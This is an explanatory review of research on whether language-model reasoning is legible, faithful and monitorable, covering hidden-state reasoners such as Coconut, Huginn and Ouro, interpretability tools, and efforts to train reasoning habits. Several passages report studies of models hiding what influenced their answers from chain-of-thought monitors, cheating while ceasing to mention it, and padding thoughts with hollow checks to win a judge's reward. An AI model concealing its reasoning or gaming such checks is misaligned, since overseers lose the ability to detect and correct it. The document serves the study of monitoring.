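Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable if an observer can use it to predict or detect what the model does. Reasoning can have one of these properties without another. For example, anyone can follow "4 × 6 = 24, less 9", but a model that has memorised the baker's exercise might answer 15 whatever its thought contained.

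Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether a chain contains every step a person would need to reach the answer. A full derivation in the wrong language gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage. A row of dots gets 0 for coverage. The researchers graded only correct answers to hard questions, since a model may not need its chain of thought for easy ones. Five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. But the grades depend only on the text, so a derivation the model had used would get the same marks as one it made up after settling on the answer.

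To test faithfulness, a researcher can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the researcher changes the thought to "4 × 6 = 26, less 9" and the model answers 17, the answer depended on the thought. If the model still answers 15, it may not have used the thought, or it may have corrected the error, so the researcher also has to read what it wrote next.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies this idea to single steps. It measures necessity (how often removing a step changes the answer) and sufficiency (how often a step is enough on its own). The score is necessity multiplied by one minus sufficiency. When judging the sentiment of reviews, Grok-4 without its reasoning mode had 7.2% necessity and 89.7% sufficiency, for a score of 0.007. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored above 0.2. But a low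 score on such an easy task may only mean the model didn't need the steps.

Monitorability depends on the observer as well as the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of it. Some add a hint to a question and test whether a monitor, usually another language model, can tell from the chain of thought that the hint changed the answer. Others test whether the monitor can tell which of a problem's few valid solutions the model followed, or whether the model cheated on a programming task. A monitor can pass such tests even when the chain of thought leaves out much of the computation, so a chain of thought can be monitorable without being completely faithful.

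### Thoughts rewarded only for prediction

The reward in reinforcement pretraining does not measure any of these properties. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* rewards Microsoft's model only when its prediction matches the text, and *RLP* rewards NVIDIA's only for the gain in log-probability. *Quiet-STaR* states that nothing in its training favours thoughts people can interpret. Zelikman and colleagues expect the thoughts to be at least partly understandable anyway, because the model that writes them learned from human text.

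The published samples fit that description. In one, a page on magnesium nitride breaks off after "can be", and the thought opens with a stray "1 --", then starts to write out the chemical equation. The page continues "formed by heating the metal". In another, the text breaks off after "tends to" while describing the first of two steps in a proof. The thought adds "in some sense - to be the more difficult", and the next word of the real text is "trickiest". A person can follow this thought, but it is only a guess at the next words and doesn't give a reason for them.

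The information-gain reward ties a thought to the prediction but doesn't ensure the gain comes from what the words mean, since a stock phrase can help just by setting the right style. One could test this by paraphrasing each thought and, separately, by changing one number and leaving the other words alone. If the model uses the meaning, the gain should remain after the paraphrase but disappear when the number changes.

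No published study appears to have run this test, or any other direct test of faithfulness, on a model trained with reinforcement pretraining. The available evidence covers what the thoughts contain, such as their collapse into templates, but not whether the model's predictions follow from that content.

*Quiet-STaR* also notes that nothing prevents harmful or biased reasoning if it is useful to the model. This follows from the reward, which favors thoughts that help predict the text. Much web text contains prejudice, and a prejudiced thought may be the best way to predict a prejudiced comment.

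### The case for monitoring written reasoning

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning gives developers an unusual opportunity to catch misbehaviour. Its authors come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations. Its main argument is that a Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it again, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. On easier tasks, a model often writes out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, which is useful but less dependable.

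This shows that some of the reasoning must appear in tokens, but not that people can understand those tokens. Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability of chains of thought to pretraining, in which a model learns to use words much as people do. They worry that longer reinforcement learning on outcomes could erode this human-like use of words, that training chains of thought to look acceptable could teach a model to leave things out, and that architectures that reason in hidden states could remove the need to write thoughts at all. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to adopt a new architecture.

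By their argument, the timing of reinforcement pretraining matters, because a developer who started it very early would be shaping a model's thoughts before the model had fully learned how people use words. Ordinary next-token training alongside it would probably help keep the thoughts readable, but RLP doesn't include the next-token loss. The existing experiments all started from models that had finished most or all of their pretraining, so they can't show how large the risk of starting early is.

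OpenAI later tested some of these worries. Monitoring the chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only actions and answers, and monitorability did not fall materially during two of the company's large reinforcement-learning runs. The results were less reassuring when OpenAI varied pretraining compute by up to a factor of about 100 across a series of models, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This would be expected if larger models do more of their reasoning inside their layers. However, OpenAI trained each size only once, and one model was clearly off the trend.

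In a follow-up, OpenAI released data and code for these evaluations and added results to the published reports on several earlier models.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that lost monitorability can be recovered. They added a post-training stage that maximises the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, which measures how much one reveals about the other. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose chains had been deliberately degraded. The objective is closely related to NVIDIA's information gain, so RLP might make thoughts more informative about a model's behaviour as a side effect. But RLP's reward is based on text a human wrote, while Anwar and colleagues used the model's own output.

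*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* takes a more sceptical view. It compares three explanations for why chains of thought help, which are that the reasoning happens in the written steps, that it happens in the hidden states, or that the model benefits from extra computation. It favours hidden states as a working hypothesis, partly because changing them can sometimes replace a written chain. This is compatible with monitoring, since Korbak and colleagues also treat the chain as an incomplete record, but it means that a clean-looking chain is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

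### Tools for reading hidden states

The simplest tool is the logit lens. A language model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix W_U to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state h at an earlier layer ℓ:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,h_\ell$$

If the model is working through the baker's problem step by step, the top token might be "24" halfway through and "15" at the end. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that intermediate layers may organise information differently from the last one, so the matrix can produce nonsense from a state that contains the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model relies on may never show up as a top token.

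A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They might collect states from thousands of bakery problems and train the probe to predict the number of rolls baked, then test it on new problems. A probe can find information that the logit lens misses, but it can also do some of the computation itself. If the state stores only the 4 and the 6, a powerful enough probe could learn to multiply them.

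Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the model's answer. Researchers run the model on two versions of a problem, one with 4 trays and one with 5, and copy a hidden state from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from 15 to 21, the copied state contained something that the answer depends on. In related tests, they delete one direction from a state (ablation) or add one (steering).

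A probe can decode information that a model does not use, and it can miss information that matters. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) studies a model that repeats a shared block of layers, and describes its probe results as showing what is accessible in the hidden states, not what the model uses. It cites earlier work in which probes recovered properties that models did not need for their task. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model across three model families. In five combinations, adding a vector steered the output even though two kinds of lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to decode the answer.

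### Coconut and CODI: reasoning moved out of words

Researchers have inspected Coconut and CODI more closely than any other hidden-state reasoners. Both feed the model's last hidden vector back in as its next input for a fixed number of steps before it answers in words. Neither learned this in pretraining. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its reasoning, and fine-tuning replaces the written steps with vectors, one step at a time, until none are left. CODI trains a written and a hidden version of the reasoning together and pushes their hidden states to match at a key token.

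In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied both methods to GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with six hidden steps each. They first cut the hidden steps short to check whether the models needed them. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers almost never changed, even with no hidden steps. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps on the same puzzles.

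This undermines an earlier interpretation of Coconut. Its developers saw the hidden steps spread probability over several branches of a puzzle and suggested that the model was searching those branches in parallel. If the model gives the same answer without those steps, the pattern can't be what makes it accurate.

The models did use some of their hidden steps on grade-school arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked there for readable reasoning. One problem was to find how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When they applied the output matrix to Coconut's hidden steps, the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum.

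They automated this search by working backwards from the answer and checking whether each number in a correct solution appeared among the top ten tokens of an earlier step. Counting numbers from the question as found, they found a complete correct solution for 93% of the correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut, and for 65% to 71% of those from the other three models. The search found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so it did not simply find whatever numbers it looked for.

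Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't need a known solution. They guess which calculation a hidden step contains, change a number in the question, and check whether the decoded result changes as it should. With the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they found a consistent chain of steps for 67% of correct answers when every check had to pass, and far fewer for wrong answers. This is stronger evidence than finding the right numbers, but the method changes the question and not the hidden state, so they don't claim that the model uses the steps they decode.

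Another reason for caution is that the decoded calculations, even if they are real, did not help these models much. Versions of each model were trained to answer directly, through written steps or through hidden steps, so all three modes learned from the same data. On arithmetic, results with hidden steps ranged from 5.9 points better than answering directly to 2.4 points worse. Written steps beat hidden ones by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

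Studies that alter the hidden vectors also reach different conclusions. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) presents continuous thoughts as structured steps that people can read and steer. It compares the vectors with the model's representations of written steps, then alters the vectors to see whether the output changes predictably. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* examines Coconut and CODI and argues that a visible pattern does not necessarily cause an answer.

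*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to reverse a model's stance on gun control. Steering the written chain of thought produced a coherent argument for the other side, while steering the hidden steps left the stance unchanged and made the output repetitive. The researchers could still identify information about the task in the hidden steps, so they suggest that changes made there can get lost when the model returns to generating text.

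*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) finds that hidden steps causally affect the output of a model that can switch between hidden and written reasoning. But nearly all of the effect came from a single transition, when the model entered its hidden block. The model would have left the block immediately afterwards if the developers had not set a minimum length. A block of six vectors may therefore contain only one step of reasoning.

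These results support a limited version of the claim. Fine-tuned models often keep a recognisable trace of the written arithmetic they learned from, and some hidden steps affect the answer. But the reasoning may be readable because Coconut and CODI both learned from correct written solutions. A model that develops hidden reasoning during pretraining has no such solutions to compress, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their methods may not work on such models.

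### Huginn: little sign of a chain

Huginn, which learned to loop during pretraining, is a better test. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer immediately, so any steps had to take place in its hidden states. Huginn got only 19% right. To avoid confusing failed reasoning with unreadable reasoning, they studied 67 questions that it had answered correctly and whose results were all single digits.

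In 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. A hidden chain of thought should make 6 prominent first and 7 later. But intermediate results and final answers both rose quickly towards the top of the ranking in the first few loops, with the final answer already ahead. The two swapped places around the sixth loop in most examples, which might mean the model was revising its answer, but there was no clear sequence of steps.

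Lu and colleagues found that what they could read depended on the layer and the decoding method. The logit lens decoded the state after the last of the four looped layers as words like "friendships" and "impulse". When they ran the same state through Huginn's final layers before decoding it, a method they call the coda lens, they got digits. For the first looped layer, the results were reversed. A researcher using only one lens could conclude that half of the model contained no arithmetic.

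Extra loops did not replace written steps either. Without a chain of thought, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and stayed near that level up to 256 loops. With a written chain of thought and 64 loops, it scored 24.9% under strict grading. Lu and colleagues did not use activation patching, and they note that their tools could have missed subtler or more distributed reasoning.

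Wang and Reid (2026) did intervene in a later study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They used a lens that accounts for the processing still to come. From 1,000 passages of text, they estimated J, the average effect of a small change in one hidden state on a later one, and then read a hidden state h by computing W_U J h. When Huginn was given "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Tokyo was readable by the second or third loop and remained so through all 16.

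Huginn receives the question again in every loop, and it seems to keep recomputing its answer from the question rather than storing Tokyo and carrying it forward. When Wang and Reid replaced the question with a slightly different one partway through, the final answer matched the new question in all 30 tests, including those where only the last few loops received the new question. The old answer faded within about two loops. On questions like these, 16 loops are not a chain of 16 steps, which may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found no sequence.

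### Ouro: readable, but hard to pin down

Ouro's hidden states are easier to read than Huginn's because Ouro's pretraining applies a loss after every loop, which trains the model to keep each result in a form its output layer can decode. Wang and Reid found that Ouro's prediction after the third loop matched its final one for 92% of tokens. Huginn's looped states, when decoded directly, matched its output at only 15% to 25% of positions.

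*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) uses this property to read Ouro, Huginn and several other looped models. For each generated token, it records the hidden state, attention weights and prediction at the end of every loop, along with the stopping signal if the model has one. It argues that this needs no approximation, because every loop ends at the same place in the network. Comparing each loop's prediction with the model's own answer shows how early the answer appears. The argument fits Ouro best. Huginn was not explicitly trained to produce a readable prediction after each loop, and Lu and colleagues' results show how much its readout depends on the decoder.

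Some of what Wang and Reid read in Ouro looks like reasoning. With the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", footwear was readable in the first loop and Italy, which the prompt doesn't name, in the second. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth. On another version of the currency question, traces of Italy became steadily more common, while traces of "euro", a plausible wrong answer, peaked in the second loop and then declined. Ouro correctly answered "lira", whereas Huginn answered "euro" and its hidden states showed hardly any trace of Italy.

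Wang and Reid tested whether such concepts affect the answer by replacing one with another, for example swapping Italy for Japan and checking whether the answer changed to yen. On Ouro, the answer switched as intended in 38% of 192 trials when they replaced the concept in loops 2, 3 and 4, and in 21% when they replaced it only in loop 2. When the loop 2 replacement failed, the new answer often became prominent at the end of that loop, then faded as the original returned. Like Huginn, Ouro seems to recompute parts of the answer from the prompt, so correcting a mistaken concept once may not be enough.

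A causal test can miss what a loop contributes if it deletes too little of the loop's state. When Wang and Reid deleted a single direction that represented the key concept in the second loop, Ouro still gave all 42 of its correct answers. When they deleted the ten directions that best described the state at each point, it gave only 6 of the 42. Deleting ten directions for random words left at least 87% of the answers intact, so the number of directions deleted does not by itself explain the loss. The later loops could apparently rebuild the single missing direction but not the ten that best described the state.

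Wang and Reid also repeated the tests on the Ouro Thinking model, which had gone through SFT on written reasoning, and got nearly the same results. Tools developed on a pretrained looped model may therefore keep working after at least some post-training.

The lens measures how a hidden state influences later computation of the next token, so it can't detect information that the model is holding but not currently using. When Wang and Reid asked models to keep an unrelated concept in mind, the lens did not detect the concept in any of them, and it could not distinguish a model that had ignored the request from one that had complied. This limitation matters for safety because the lens could also miss a plan that a model is keeping for later.

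### Does hidden reasoning escape a monitor?

An observer may still be able to catch bad behaviour without decoding every step. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that write their reasoning with models that carry it out in a few continuous states, as Coconut does. The questions contain hints, and a monitor must tell whether the model relied on them. Models differ in how often they follow a hint, so the study compares them across a range of reliance rates to keep the comparison fair. It also cites a case in which a probe detected misaligned reasoning in a deliberately corrupted Coconut-style model whose output looked fine.

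A monitor that reads a model's hidden states may be no more informative than one that reads only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict from a looped model's states whether its answer would be correct. A language model fine-tuned to read only the visible tokens did about as well when comparing different questions. Any claim that a probe reveals hidden reasoning needs a text-only control like this one.

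Pretrained looped models can loop as well as write a chain of thought, and the extra computation per token might reduce how much they need to write down. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this on Ouro's Thinking models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt presents the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor judges whether the chain of thought states that the model relied on it.

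Some correct answers would have been correct without the guess, so the score allows for this. If a is the accuracy without the guess, b the accuracy with it, and f the share of correct answers in which the monitor detects reliance, then

$$\text{score}=\min\left(\frac{f}{(b-a)/b},\,1\right)$$

Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 80% when the guess is present. Then at least half of the correct answers depend on the guess, and a monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers scores 0.6.

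The effects were clearest when the prompt also told the model not to reveal what had influenced it. The table gives the scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model under that instruction.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The chain-of-thought scores changed little on the other five tasks. Changes in accuracy did not explain the declines. In some examples, the model with more loops left out the user's guess or presented it as an independent check on its own work. The result shows that extra hidden computation can reduce what a model reveals when it has a reason to conceal something, but the effect might differ in a model trained with eight loops throughout, since Ouro finished its pretraining with four.

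Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is noisier because the models differ in their data and post-training. It is still relevant to GPT-6 Astra, which some observers have speculated is a looped model. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for Astra. But more capable models tend to be less monitorable, so the drop alone is not good evidence of looping.

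## Can designers choose how a model reasons?

Getting a model to reason more is fairly easy. Reinforcement learning lengthened DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought without showing it any examples of long ones. It is harder to get a model to reason in a chosen way. Designers would have to name a habit in advance, such as checking an answer against the question, train for it, and show that the model actually uses it to solve problems.

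Most of the methods covered so far don't try to control how a model reasons. Microsoft's RPT and NVIDIA's RLP reward any thought that improves a prediction, and Meta's thinking mid-training leaves the style of thought to the annotator. A few experiments target a specific reasoning habit, though mostly in small models and on puzzles.

### Four habits and two models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. The researchers traced the difference to four habits. The invented examples below use the numbers 5, 6 and 9 and a target of 21 (the baker's calculation with 5 trays).

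| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking | "5 × 6 − 9 = 21, which matches the target" |
| Backtracking | "5 + 6 + 9 = 20, one short; go back and try multiplying" |
| Setting subgoals | "First make a number well above 21, then subtract" |
| Working backwards | "21 + 9 = 30, so 5 and 6 have to make 30" |

Qwen already used some of these reasoning behaviors before reinforcement learning, especially checking its work and backtracking, while Llama rarely did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes writes, so it had less to strengthen in Llama.

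To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions that showed the habits, a step they call priming. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Priming with meaningless filler of similar length did not help, so the benefit came from the habits rather than from longer answers. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones.

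They also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text, filtered and rewritten to contain more of the four habits. Llama again improved along much the same path as Qwen. Of all their tests, this one bears most directly on pretraining, because changing the documents Llama was trained on changed how it later learned to reason.

The comparison between Qwen and Llama is weaker evidence than the changes made to Llama alone, because the two models differ in many other ways. Researchers still disagree about why Qwen models improve even with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations, including that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave consistent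 gains on a new benchmark without leaked problems. Leaked answers matter less in Countdown, where a program can generate new puzzles, but Qwen's pretraining data may still have included similar games.

### Setting the amount of backtracking

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, controlled the amount of backtracking in training data by using programs to write solutions with a fixed number of backtracks. Each backtrack consists of a wrong turn, an acknowledgement of the error, and a return to the last point that was still correct. They trained models on these solutions with SFT, then applied reinforcement learning.

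The table gives the final accuracy of two 3-billion-parameter models, with Qwen first and Llama second. The task in Arc-1D is to find the rule that turns one row of coloured cells into another. "Low" means one backtrack per solution, "medium" means two and "high" means three, except in Sudoku, where medium means five and high means ten.

| Backtracks shown | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
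| None | 90.1 / 91.5 | 38.9 / 37.6 | 14.4 / 9.6 |
| Low | 86.9 / 85.3 | 69.7 / 63.0 | 0.0 / 23.4 |
| Medium | 86.1 / 87.2 | 60.8 / 48.2 | 28.9 / 25.2 |
| High | 84.8 / 82.6 | 32.4 / 44.4 | 0.0 / 26.9 |

Once both models had learned from the same solutions, Llama did roughly as well as Qwen, as Gandhi and colleagues would predict. Backtracking helped only on puzzles that needed a search. The two zeros for Sudoku show how unstable the training could be. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) also found that, after supervised training, backtracking is not always the best way to use computation when answering.

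Response length can't explain the Countdown results. Qwen's responses averaged about 110 tokens when the examples had no backtracks, 800 with one and 750 with three, yet accuracy was less than half as high with three as with one. The lengths also suggest that the designers chose to teach backtracking, but reinforcement learning set how often the model did it. A Countdown example with one backtrack takes only a few lines, so a model that writes 800 tokens is probably backtracking many times.

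Examples can be incorrect, but they have to match the question. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues primed models with short solutions written by another copy of the model, and on most tasks the wrong solutions worked about as well as the right ones. When they paired each question in the backtracking examples with the solution to a different question, reinforcement learning barely worked.

### Learning from mistakes during pretraining

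Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu (2024), in Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, built the habit of correcting mistakes into a model's pretraining data from the start. The data consisted of program-generated, grade-school-style math problems in which some quantities depend on others. Before some solution steps, they inserted as a mistake the name of a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, then a marker meaning "go back". For the baker, this might read "Rolls left: go back. Rolls baked: 4 × 6 = 24. Rolls left: 24 − 9 = 15."

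The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, a model trained on error-free solutions reached 78% accuracy, while one trained with mistakes inserted at a rate of 50% reached 94%. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the second model saw fewer problems.

Even at a rate of 20%, a model trained this way went back to correct mistakes fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Correct steps were still the most likely continuation in the training data, so the model usually wrote those and used the marker only when needed.

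Correcting an error turned out to be a different skill from detecting one. With very light extra training, the model pretrained on error-free solutions could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But when the researchers used this signal to make the model rewrite bad steps, its accuracy on one set of hard problems rose only from 78% to about 80%.

They then tried to add the skill after pretraining. One method was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources because it freezes the original parameters and trains only small additions to them. The table shows accuracy averaged over all their tests, with mistakes inserted at a rate of 20%.

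| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free solutions only | 91.8% |
| Error-free solutions, then LoRA on corrected mistakes (best setting) | 92.9% |
| Error-free solutions, then equally long full training on corrected mistakes | 96.9% |
| Corrected mistakes from the start | 96.2% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections belong in the pretraining corpus. Their results make a good case against relying on LoRA to add the skill later, but full training did add it, using as many tokens as the original pretraining.

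This seems to conflict with the results on Llama, which learned to backtrack from a short round of fine-tuning. Llama could probably do so because its pretraining data included web text, where people sometimes correct themselves. Essential AI's tests on OLMo 2 suggest that ordinary pretraining teaches some error correction, which light fine-tuning could then make more frequent. The models that Ye and colleagues pretrained on error-free solutions had no corrections in their training data. Few developers will start from such a model, so for most of them a short round of fine-tuning after pretraining may be enough.

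The habit was also narrow, since every mistake was of the same kind. Training helped even when the inserted text was not always a mistake. When the researchers inserted the name of a randomly chosen later step, average accuracy reached 95.5% at a rate of 10%, but fell to 74.6% at a rate of 50%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning not to skip ahead, which is useful but different from noticing a mistake.

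### What reinforcement learning keeps

Later training can weaken a habit that designers add early. When Gandhi and colleagues primed models with all four habits at once, reinforcement learning on Countdown strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a similar narrowing in models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters pretrained on mixtures of mathematical data. Reinforcement learning amplified one style of answer from the mixture and suppressed the rest.

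Training on varied problems can help a model retain more than one way of reasoning. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, working backwards, or using either method at random. Half the puzzles gave the starting number and asked for the result, which suits working forwards. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The model that had learned both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method to use on each puzzle.

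Neither of the single-method models developed the method it lacked. The mix of training problems also affected how often a model used each method. When 90% of the training puzzles suited working forwards, the model worked forwards about 90% of the time. Designers can therefore influence how a model reasons by choosing its training problems, without rewarding any particular style of reasoning.

Other experiments show that models can learn procedures through reinforcement learning that nobody demonstrated. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on strings of letters and rules for shortening them. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "a" in two steps. During reinforcement learning, the model practiced on strings too long to shorten one step at a time within 256 tokens. The pretrained model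 solved none of the hardest ones in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It merged steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a".

These shortcuts emerged when shortening steps often followed one another in the pretraining text, but not with a control corpus that had a similar share of shortening steps and fewer in a row. A designer could therefore arrange pretraining text to make some procedures easier for a model to discover, though which one it used would still depend on what earns the reward.

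The two studies are compatible if merging familiar neighbouring steps is much easier than inventing a whole method. But *Primitives and Paths* found, using small models and artificial tasks, that even models that reliably carried out each step sometimes failed to learn to combine them, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to reinforce. It also found that a modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough to overcome this problem.

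### A habit or a form of words

A model can learn the wording of a reasoning habit without learning the habit itself. Cai and colleagues published a Countdown response from a model trained on their shuffled examples. The model writes that its result is not correct, goes back a step, reaches 933 and writes that this matches the problem. But its final answer is an expression whose value is far from 933. A count of phrases would still credit this model with both checking and backtracking.

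Stronger models don't fail this badly, but much of their checking doesn't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer as it was, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what a designer would want.

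Kang, Deng and colleagues then shortened solutions by stronger models so that each contained between one and six candidate answers, and fine-tuned two models on them, keeping the total number of tokens equal. The models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often, and only 0.3 from correcting a wrong one. Training on more reflection therefore made the models better at mathematics but hardly better at reflecting, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

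A check that confirms an answer may still be a real check, since most sums that people check are also right. One way to find out is to look for something inside the model that controls checking. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, asked three 32-billion-parameter models to rate their confidence each time they proposed an answer. From the hidden states at those points, they calculated a direction that separates high confidence from low. Adding this direction partway through a response removed about four repeated proposals and 1,300 tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it made the models recheck their answers more often. Backtracking in these models therefore seems to depend partly on an internal measure of confidence, not only on a learned writing style.

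*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning for reasoning uses representations formed during pretraining. A direction taken from a base model's activations made the fine-tuned version backtrack, although the direction did not correspond to words like "Wait". *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also concludes that self-reflection develops during pretraining, and describes a way to increase or reduce it without further training.

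Designers can also choose a habit by adding such directions while a model runs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) did this to make models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more or less often. The control is not very precise. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, changing a model's confidence also changed how often it backtracked, while a direction based on commitment to an answer had little effect on confidence. A designer who wanted less repetition could end up with a model that sounds more certain than it should.

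There is less evidence on whether a trained habit carries over to new kinds of problem. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite solutions to MATH problems so that each contained one mistake and a recovery. With the rewritten solutions, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 25.7% after post-training, compared with 20.8% with the originals. The gain may have come from the recoveries, the stronger model's rewriting, or both. Practice at one kind of search doesn't always help with another kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning on Countdown alone raised another Qwen model's score on that game from 0.4% to 47.9%, but lowered its score on logic puzzles about who lives in which house from 25.4% to 14.3%.

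### Shaping what a model tends to say and do

Some of the more ambitious attempts to shape models during pretraining target behaviour rather than reasoning. *Self-Improving Pretraining* (2026), from Meta, splits documents into a beginning and a continuation. A stronger, post-trained model rewrites the continuation to make it safer or better. A judge then compares the original, the rewrite and attempts by the model being trained. Early in training, the model learns mostly from the originals and rewrites. As it improves, reinforcement learning increasingly rewards its own good continuations.

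With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Meta reports relative improvements over ordinary pretraining of 18.5% in safety and 36.2% in factuality. A safety score that started at 60, for example, would rise to about 71. Language models also judged the results, so if the evaluating judge and the training judge missed the same flaws, the results would look better than they are. The method shows that developers can push a small model towards chosen qualities before post-training, but not that the model reasons differently about what is safe or true, because the judge sees only the continuation.

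Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a less direct influence in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved systems reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

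This is better evidence of lasting control than the studies of reasoning habits provide, because none of them followed a habit from pretraining through full post-training. But it concerns which actions a model tends to choose rather than how it reasons. A model could choose the harmless action because it has weighed the consequences, or because its training text describes AI systems as choosing such actions. The rate of harmless choices doesn't show which, and the difference would matter in a situation the documents didn't cover.

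### Rewarding how a thought looks

Developers could try to shape how a model reasons by having a judge read its thoughts and reward the good ones, but the judge can evaluate only the text. If it rewards every visible check, the easiest way for the model to earn the reward is to add "Let me check: yes, 15 is right" to every answer. If the judge also requires a calculation, the model could learn to write "15 + 9 = 24" by rote and keep its answer whatever the result.

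Korbak and colleagues also worry that a model punished for thoughts about cheating may keep cheating and only stop mentioning it. That would be worse than no penalty, because it removes the evidence a monitor would have used.

Choosing examples puts less pressure on a model to make its reasoning look good than rewarding its thoughts does. Gandhi and colleagues filtered web text for good reasoning habits only once, so the model could not change its writing to get past the filter. In reinforcement learning, a model produces new attempts at every step, and training strengthens whatever the judge approves. It therefore seems safer to introduce a habit through examples and then reward only results.

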